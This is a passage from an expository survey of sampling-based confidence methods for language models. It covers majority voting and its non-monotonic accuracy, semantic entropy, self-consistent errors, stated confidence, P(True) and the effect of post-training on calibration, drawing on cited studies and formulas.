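Different models can share errors, so polling several of them may not correct a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are one possible reason for the gap, and another is that an equal vote lets weaker models outvote the best one. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but this is weak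 evidence of what the group knows, because 15 random guessers would reach 98.7% if each question had four options.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Taking more samples raises the chance that self-consistency returns the model's most likely answer. On a set of questions, accuracy approaches the share on which that answer is correct, which can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a single sample. The common claim that "Accuracy improves monotonically with N", where N is the number of samples, is therefore false in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the properties of self-consistency.

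Liu constructs five sets of two-option questions on which a single sample is right 75% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote on each set.

| Mix of questions (chance that one sample is right) | 1 vote | 5 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 at 100%, 1/4 at 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2/3 at 100%, 1/3 at 25% | 75% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| 7/12 at 100%, 5/24 at 60%, 5/24 at 20% | 75% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
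| 7/10 at 90%, 3/10 at 40% | 75% | 78.9% | 70% |
| 24/49 at 100%, 25/49 at 51% | 75% | 75.4% | 100% |

In the fourth row, accuracy peaks at five votes, and at 23 votes it falls below its starting point. After a few votes, the questions at 90% have little left to gain. Those at 40% are closer to an even split, so they keep getting worse for longer. Anyone who tested only one, three and five votes on this set would see steady improvement and might wrongly conclude that more votes would help further.

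Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two graded responses per question are enough to put bounds on accuracy with three votes and with unlimited votes. This is because two responses per question reveal how much difficulty varies between questions, which one response cannot. But Liu also proves that no fixed number of responses per question is enough to determine accuracy with unlimited votes in every case, however many questions are tested.

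In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found such reversals in GPT-3.5, an older model. They tested it on four multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On AVERITEC, a fact-checking test with 500 claims and four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell on high-school physics questions.

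A question is easy for a given model if unlimited votes would get it right, which means its vote margin is positive. It is hard if unlimited votes would get it wrong, which means the margin is negative. In one easy AVERITEC example, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. In a hard one, a single call gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. With more votes, accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones, so the reversal in overall accuracy came from combining the two groups.

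For two-option questions, they derive the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions has accuracy p₁, above 50%, and the rest have accuracy p₂, below 50%, then accuracy peaks at about

$$K^{*} = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

The formula applies only when accuracy rises first and falls later, which requires the hard questions to be closer to 50% than the easy ones. It gives 4.6 for the fourth row of the table, and the nearest odd number is indeed five. If the easy questions are closer to 50%, accuracy can dip and then recover, as in the third row.

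Chen, Davis and colleagues also tried asking the model, before the vote, to discard answers it judged wrong. This did not prevent reversals. On the physics questions, accuracy with the filter first fell and then rose.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of success on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of success on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while 65.7% of the questions got worse. A few large gains, of up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, outweighed many losses. A question that a model answers correctly 10% of the time can lose only 10 points, whereas one it answers correctly 40% of the time can gain up to 60 if the correct answer is the most common one.

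### Five votes on very small models

How often voting replaces a right answer with a wrong one matters most where models are weak and computation is scarce, as on phones. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-1B-it, each at 16-bit precision and in a compressed version that stores its parameters in 4 bits. For the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500, they compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples at temperature 0.7. "Corrected" is the share of problems where greedy decoding was wrong and the vote was right, and "spoiled" is the reverse.

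| Model and test | Greedy | Vote | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 4-bit, GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4-bit, GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 16-bit, MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
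| Gemma 16-bit, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4-bit, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting corrected wrong answers on between 4% and 12.5% of problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on between 3% and 10.5%. The net gain can be small even when many outcomes change. Qwen at 16 bits gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, but voting changed whether the answer was correct on 22.5% of the problems.

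The one overall loss, from 12.5% to 9.5%, is weak evidence that voting makes that model worse. Voting spoiled 14 correct answers and corrected 8 wrong ones, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues used one random seed per setting, so their confidence intervals do not cover the variation between runs. They say the first experiment they would add is repeated runs of the two Qwen versions.

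Most of the harm came from narrow wins. In 80–90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had no more than two votes out of five. In 42–67% of the spoiled cases, the correct answer was among the five samples, but the vote did not select it. Five samples from Qwen at 16 bits contained 3.8 different answers on average, and the winner had at most two votes on 72% of problems. Compressing Qwen to 4 bits raised the average to 4.2 different answers and the share of problems with winners with at most two votes to 84%.

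Yang and colleagues argue that drawing more samples may not help, because the model's most likely answer may be wrong. But two votes out of five are poor evidence of which answer is most likely. In some of the spoiled problems, the correct answer may have been the most likely one and lost the vote by chance, in which case more samples would help. Yang and colleagues expect larger votes to do less harm but did not test any.

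They propose instead to decide before voting whether a vote is worthwhile. A perfect rule for choosing between the greedy answer and the vote would beat always voting by exactly the spoiled share. It would also take little compute, since it would run the vote only on the problems that the vote corrects.

The practical rule starts with the greedy answer, which takes one run of the model. The simplest version averages the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens over the whole answer, and skips the vote if the average is large. A second version uses logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 12 features. Four come from the greedy run, including its length and how spread out the token probabilities were. The other eight are counts from the prompt, such as the number of words, digits and commas. The classifier learns from problems with known answers to predict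 whether a vote would turn a wrong answer into a right one. For each model, Yang and colleagues set the threshold to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting.

| Both tests combined | Votes skipped | Average runs per problem | Accuracy kept by the rule | Accuracy kept by never voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 16-bit | 86.0% | 1.56 | 98.1% | 95.0% |
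| Qwen 4-bit | 99.3% | 1.03 | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 16-bit | 44.7% | 3.21 | 98.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4-bit | 57.9% | 2.68 | 98.5% | 84.7% |

The last two columns are relative to always voting, which takes five runs. For Qwen, the rule has little advantage over never voting, because voting hardly helped that model. The rule is more useful for Gemma, where it keeps most of the benefit of voting and saves 36–46% of the runs.

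The savings are better established than the accuracy. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy retained range from 76% to 86%, and the thresholds were tuned on the same problems that produced these results. The savings calculation also counts the greedy answer as one of the five votes, although the experiments drew five new samples. Without that reuse, the lowest saving across the four settings would be 25% instead of 36%. The study covers only mathematics, five votes and models with at most about a billion parameters, and it does not compare the rule with methods that stop sampling early.

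In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, two other rules also saved computation, and they changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always using 64 votes. One stopped after eight samples if at least six agreed, and the other used the average uncertainty over tokens in four samples. In both studies, a perfect rule would have been clearly more accurate than always voting, but none of these practical rules was.

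### What a vote leaves unused

A correct answer that loses the vote still shows that the model can reach it. Coverage measures this ability: it is the share of questions on which at least one sample is right. If one sample is right with probability q, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, can only rise with more samples, whatever the vote margin. At a success rate of 1%, coverage is 63% with 100 samples and almost 100% with 1,000. A vote over the same samples will fail if any wrong answer is substantially more common than 1%.

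Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answers by majority vote and by two methods that use a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

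Coverage overstates ability if a model reaches the right answer by luck. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's reasoning chains that reached correct answers on GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. On the hardest problems, where at most a tenth of the samples were right, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose reference answer was wrong. Most of these rare successes were therefore real solutions that a good enough checker could have recognised. Coverage is much less informative on multiple-choice tests, because 16 random guesses would include the right option on 99% of four-option questions.

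When a program can check each attempt, even rare successes are usable. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, because each project's own tests could identify a working fix. For 11.3% of the faults, the same fix could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, but excluding those faults produced similar results.

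## Agreement among samples as a measure of confidence

When no program can check the attempts, the vote count still gives some indication of whether to trust the winning answer. Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains agreeing on the winning answer was "highly correlated with accuracy" on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the model may not know the answer. Measuring agreement requires no samples beyond those already drawn for the vote.

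The relation is weaker on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The participants sampled each question from GPQA Diamond and AIME 50 times at temperature 1. Ding measured the rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) between the majority answer's vote share and whether that answer was right. The correlation was positive in all 12 comparisons, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was lowest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. That model's vote share averaged 89%, which left little variation to separate right answers from wrong ones.

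### From vote share to probability

A vote share estimates how often the model gives the winning answer. If that probability is p, the share among m samples varies around it with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard error of that answer's share is about 14 percentage points with 10 samples and 7 with 40. Small samples also inflate the winning share, because the vote selects whichever answer happened to come up most. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a winning share of at least 40% in every set of five samples, since at least two of the five must match.

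Even an exact share measures only how often the model gives an answer. It equals the chance that the answer is right only if the model's answer probabilities are calibrated, which sampling does not ensure. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to about 84% and 16%, but the leading answer is no more likely to be right.

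An answer's vote share can understate or overstate its chance of being right. If the wrong answers are widely scattered, an answer with 40% of the votes may nearly always be right. In Ding's data, vote share overstated accuracy. GPT-4.1's majority answers on GPQA Diamond received 89% of the votes on average, but only 48% of them were right. The ECE was 0.41, equal to the gap between those two figures, so almost all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.42, worse than the score of about 0.25 from ignoring the votes and reporting 48% confidence every time. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

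GPT-4.1 had no instruction to reason step by step in these tests. Adding that instruction lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and a few GPQA answer keys may be wrong. But Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version of GPT-4.1 and again found an average share of 89%, an accuracy of 48% and an ECE of 0.41. In a small test of Anthropic's models, also on 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

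A user can correct vote shares as a measure of confidence by using questions with known answers. The user samples each question, sorts the results by vote share and records how often the majority was right at each level. A share of 80% or more from GPT-4.1 on questions like these would then count as 52% confidence. The correction applies only to the same model, prompt, temperature, number of samples and kind of question. It also requires a fair number of labeled questions, since 100 at a given level are enough to estimate accuracy there only to within about 10 percentage points. Even after correction, a right answer and a wrong answer get the same confidence if both are unanimous.

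More samples cannot replace the labels, because they strengthen the lead of the most common answer whether or not it is right. Li and Long therefore conclude that agreement without labels can certify only that an answer is stable.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Vote shares are hard to compute when answers are sentences, because one idea can have many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the sampled answers by meaning and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. They call this measure semantic entropy.

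Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be too. The test includes the question, because "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" but does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" A small language model trained to recognise entailment checks for it in both directions. Its judgements matched human labels on 92.7% of the cases that Kuhn and colleagues checked from one dataset and 95.5% of those from another. Each new answer needs a comparison with only one member of each existing group, so grouping takes little compute compared with generating the answers.

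If p(c) is the probability of the group with meaning c, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The original version computes p(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the share of samples in the group, so it also works when token probabilities are unavailable.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is

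$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because the calculation uses natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Comparing raw text instead of meaning can raise the entropy. If the seven Canberra answers come in four wordings, used three, two, one and one times, and the two Sydney answers are worded differently from each other, the entropy rises to 1.83 and the leading answer's share falls from 70% to 30%. The model would look close to guessing, although most of its answers agree.

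Unlike vote share, which uses only the top answer, entropy uses the whole distribution of answers. A 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both have a vote share of 70%, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. The second split is more uncertain by entropy, even though its top answer has a larger lead.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Just counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

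Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reported a larger test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

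They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They withheld any supporting passages to make the questions harder. The six models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 as the answer to mark. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

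| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy from token probabilities, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

The version based only on counts did about as well as the one based on token probabilities. The advantage over ungrouped entropy is good evidence for grouping, since both use the same samples. The probe is a weaker comparison because it was a simple classifier trained on only 400 questions per dataset.

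Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they measured uncertainty as the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This measure separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking the model directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

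Grouping can fail when answers differ in how much detail they give. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". Because "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Temperature and the number of samples

As with voting, the best temperature for semantic entropy balances variety against accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Instruction tuning may explain the contrast. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, which is not instruction-tuned. Tuned models tend to give less varied answers, so they may need a higher temperature to produce the same variety.

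Entropy estimated from few samples tends to be too low because rare answers do not appear. An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from ten samples 35% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough to rank answers by reliability. But ranking is easier than estimating a probability, and a vote share from 20 samples can be off by 10 percentage points or more.

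### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among samples cannot be used to detect an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They measured how well each signal separated correct answers from self-consistent errors, and then from errors that varied across samples. The table shows the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

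| Signal | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy scores so poorly on repeated errors largely because of how they are defined. An error counts as repeated only if the samples agree, so its entropy is close to zero. Many correct answers have slightly higher entropy, which is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The lower scores of the other signals are more informative because the definition does not involve those signals. These scores show that repeated errors also look more like correct answers in the model's token probabilities and internal activations.

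How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counts them on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.7. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was right 69.9% of the time and unanimous on 82% of questions. It was unanimous but wrong on 19% of questions, which is nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers and almost two-thirds of its errors. Gemma-2-9B was unanimous but wrong on 14%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 5%. Llama was less accurate than Qwen and was unanimous on only 36% of questions. On a second financial dataset, all three models were unanimous but wrong on between 4% and 7% of questions.

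Stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be repeated across samples. Tan and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92–97% of the 77 questions in an official law-school admission test. Their few errors were also identical in all five samples. A unanimous answer on that test is very likely to be right, but agreement doesn't help identify the unanimous answers that are wrong.

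These counts depend on the number of samples, the temperature and the kind of question, as well as on the model. If a model makes the same error 95% of the time, the error will appear in all of five samples 77% of the time, all of eight 66% of the time, and all of fifteen only 46% of the time. Lower temperatures also make unanimity more common. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompt instead of the random seed, and found that most errors on TruthfulQA recurred under every prompt, whereas many more of the errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, looked random. Models probably learned the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA from their training text.

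A strong preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce most of this agreement. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the results with real wrong majorities. The simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For the GPT-4.1 family, in Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. Letting the preference vary between runs was enough to account for the rest, and such variation is plausible because the participants had used different prompts.

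If a fixed preference causes the agreement, more samples of the same prompt will only repeat it, but changing the prompt can expose it. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer under every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Some of the original agreement therefore depended on the order of the options.

### Comparison with cheaper signals

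Ten answers from Qwen3-8B to a competition mathematics problem would use more than 50,000 tokens with reasoning on, while asking for a confidence figure adds only a few tokens to a single answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared vote share with stated confidence on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 sets of questions. For stated confidence over several samples, they averaged the figures from the samples that gave the majority answer. They also tested the plain average of vote share and stated confidence.

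| AUROC | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A single stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between two samples did, and combining both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight samples. This is partly because two samples can only give a vote share of 50% or 100%, so many pairs of answers tie, and stated confidence breaks those ties. The relative weight of the two signals hardly mattered, as long as neither weight was zero.

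Stated confidence did worse than sampling on some tasks. On 60 AIME problems, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.664 for a single stated confidence figure, and vote share also did better on law questions. On one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short reasoning for the same number of tokens. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

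Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, so their results do not show which signal gives better probabilities. Ding compared the calibration of three signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for vote share, 0.32 for the average of ten stated confidence figures and 0.39 for P(True). The sample is too small to rank them, but none was close to calibrated.

Token entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token, is available from a single run. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested it on Google's Gemma 3 4B with 1,000 trivia questions. The entropy of the first token gave an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence, because the model reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten samples, but that does not measure agreement, since the score is based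 on how many samples were correct and so requires knowing the answer. Token signals can be unreliable when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi found that on Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on.

Probes are the most accurate of the single-run signals in these studies. On Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the final layer reached 0.805 and the best one, on a middle layer, reached 0.837. In the tests of repeated errors above, however, probes generally did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. Tan and colleagues improved detection of repeated errors by having a second model read the answer and training another probe on that model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter reader and to 0.879 with a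 70-billion-parameter one. A second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

A developer could also train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single run, or train the model to state its own vote share. Neither method needs answers graded for correctness, because the training targets come from the model's own samples. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is zero and the vote share is 100%, just as they would be for an answer it knows. Even a perfect prediction of either measure would therefore miss the error, as the measure itself does.

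## The probability a model gives to its own answer being true

Researchers can show the model one answer and measure the probability it gives to that answer being true, instead of comparing many samples. Kadavath and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic in 2022, and later studies still use it. Kadavath's team worked mainly with four base models, trained only to predict text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

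### Why lettered options work

A model can judge its own answers only if its probabilities match how often it is right, so "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" starts by testing this on multiple-choice questions. One example asks who the first US president was, with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The prompt ends where the answer should begin, and the probability of each letter as the next token is the model's confidence in that option.

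The largest models were well calibrated in this format on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. It was also good on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that these models found difficult. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably related across the BIG-bench tasks, so the models were not well calibrated merely because they knew the answers.

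Labeling the options with letters improves calibration because the model can then choose an option with a single token, so the option's probability is not split among different wordings. Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full.

This success depended on having concrete options to compare. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. If the options are Obama, Washington, Jackson and "none of the above", a model has to decide whether the best of the three names is good enough, as well as which one is best. The change can also leave a question without one clear answer, but Kadavath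 and colleagues thought it reasonable for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

A true-or-false format gave better results. For each question, the models judged the correct option and one random wrong option separately. The largest model was again well calibrated on BIG-bench, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### How P(True) works

P(True) applies the true-or-false format to an answer that the model has produced. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the procedure is as follows:

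1. The model answers the question at temperature 1. Suppose it answers James Monroe, which is wrong.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives James Monroe as the proposed answer and asks whether this is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The prompt stops just before the letter, and the software reads the probability of (A) as the next token. If that is 20%, P(True) is 20%.

The model doesn't have to write anything in the last step, so the judgement costs little more than reading the prompt.

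In another version, the prompt lists five of the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before the same question about Monroe. For the third president, the samples are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. This version combines repeated sampling with self-judgement, because the model can use both the counts that a vote would use (two for Jefferson, one for Monroe) and whatever else it has learned about presidents.

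The hand-written examples in the prompt include cases where counting the samples that agree would be little use. In one, somebody shot something that "went swish", and the ideas for the missing word are gun, bullet, arrow, basketball and rifle. Each appears once, so a count cannot pick out basketball, the only one that fits. Another example asks for the name of a celebrated civil rights leader. Several answers would be right, so disagreement among samples would not indicate error.

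### What improved the judgements

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in passages, GSM8K and short programming problems. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the ability to judge answers improved faster than the ability to produce them. Brier scores are less useful for comparing model sizes here, because the small models got almost everything wrong on the harder tasks and could score well by calling every answer false.

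Solved examples mattered most for calibration. With only the fixed prompt, which contained six mixed examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but poorly estimated the chance that an answer was right. It was typically close to 50%, and almost every arithmetic answer got more than 50%. Twenty examples from the same task made the probabilities reasonably accurate but changed AUROC much less. The models could already rank their answers, so the examples mainly corrected the scale. They probably helped partly by showing how often answers to such questions are right. The examples need correct labels, so a well-calibrated P(True) depends on marked answers, as a corrected vote share does.

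Showing the model its other samples improved results significantly on tasks with short answers, but helped less on code and GSM8K, where each sample is a full solution. Combining 20 examples with the extra samples gave the best Brier score on every task. But if all five samples contain the same wrong answer, the list provides no evidence against it.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

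The models were worse at judging their own samples than at judging options that people had written. A random wrong option can be absurd, such as Michael Jackson as the first president. But a model usually gives a fair amount of probability to the wrong answers it samples, so they are closer to the border between what it treats as true and what it treats as false. The models may also have been overconfident about their own samples, although a base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's.

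Kadavath and colleagues tested how much the source of an answer matters by having models of each size judge samples from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and samples from smaller models were easier for models of all sizes to judge.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in newer, instruction-tuned models. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges wrote out their reasoning and then gave a verdict instead of a probability. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the judges caught a much smaller share of the errors and accepted only slightly more of the correct solutions. Weaker models can therefore gain more from having their answers checked. Filtering the solutions with GPT-4o shrank the accuracy gap between Google's 9- and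 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models by 75.7%.

On harder mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps in their own and one another's solutions. All three caught errors most easily in solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini and GPT-5 both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's misses were at least partly due to the errors being hard to catch, rather than to a blind spot for its own work.

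### What preference training does to the probabilities

Most people use models that were trained further after learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, and training makes the kinds of response they prefer more likely. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models, and their answer probabilities looked very badly calibrated.

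Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three different tests by applying a temperature of 2.5 to the finished probabilities, using the same formula as in sampling. When there are two options, this changes 95% to about 76% and 99% to about 86%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Since one temperature worked on all three tests, the training seems to have exaggerated the models' preferences without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this method could not repair. Researchers still use a single temperature, fitted on questions with known answers, as the baseline for newer corrections, as in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026).

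GPT-4 is the best-known example of a model whose calibration worsened after post-training. In 2023, OpenAI published charts of the model's calibration before and after post-training, based on the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D on part of MMLU. Its confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The charts only compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they do not show which part was responsible.

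A later model can be better calibrated than an earlier one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, among GPT-4's answers to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, those it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. Answers with similar confidence from the older GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, a version further trained to imitate example responses, and that second version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

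Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the difference to what each kind of training rewards. A two-option case shows the idea. Suppose that (A) is the right answer to a share q of some group of similar questions, and that the model gives (A) a probability of s on each of them. Training on text penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text contains the right answers, the average penalty is

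$$-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

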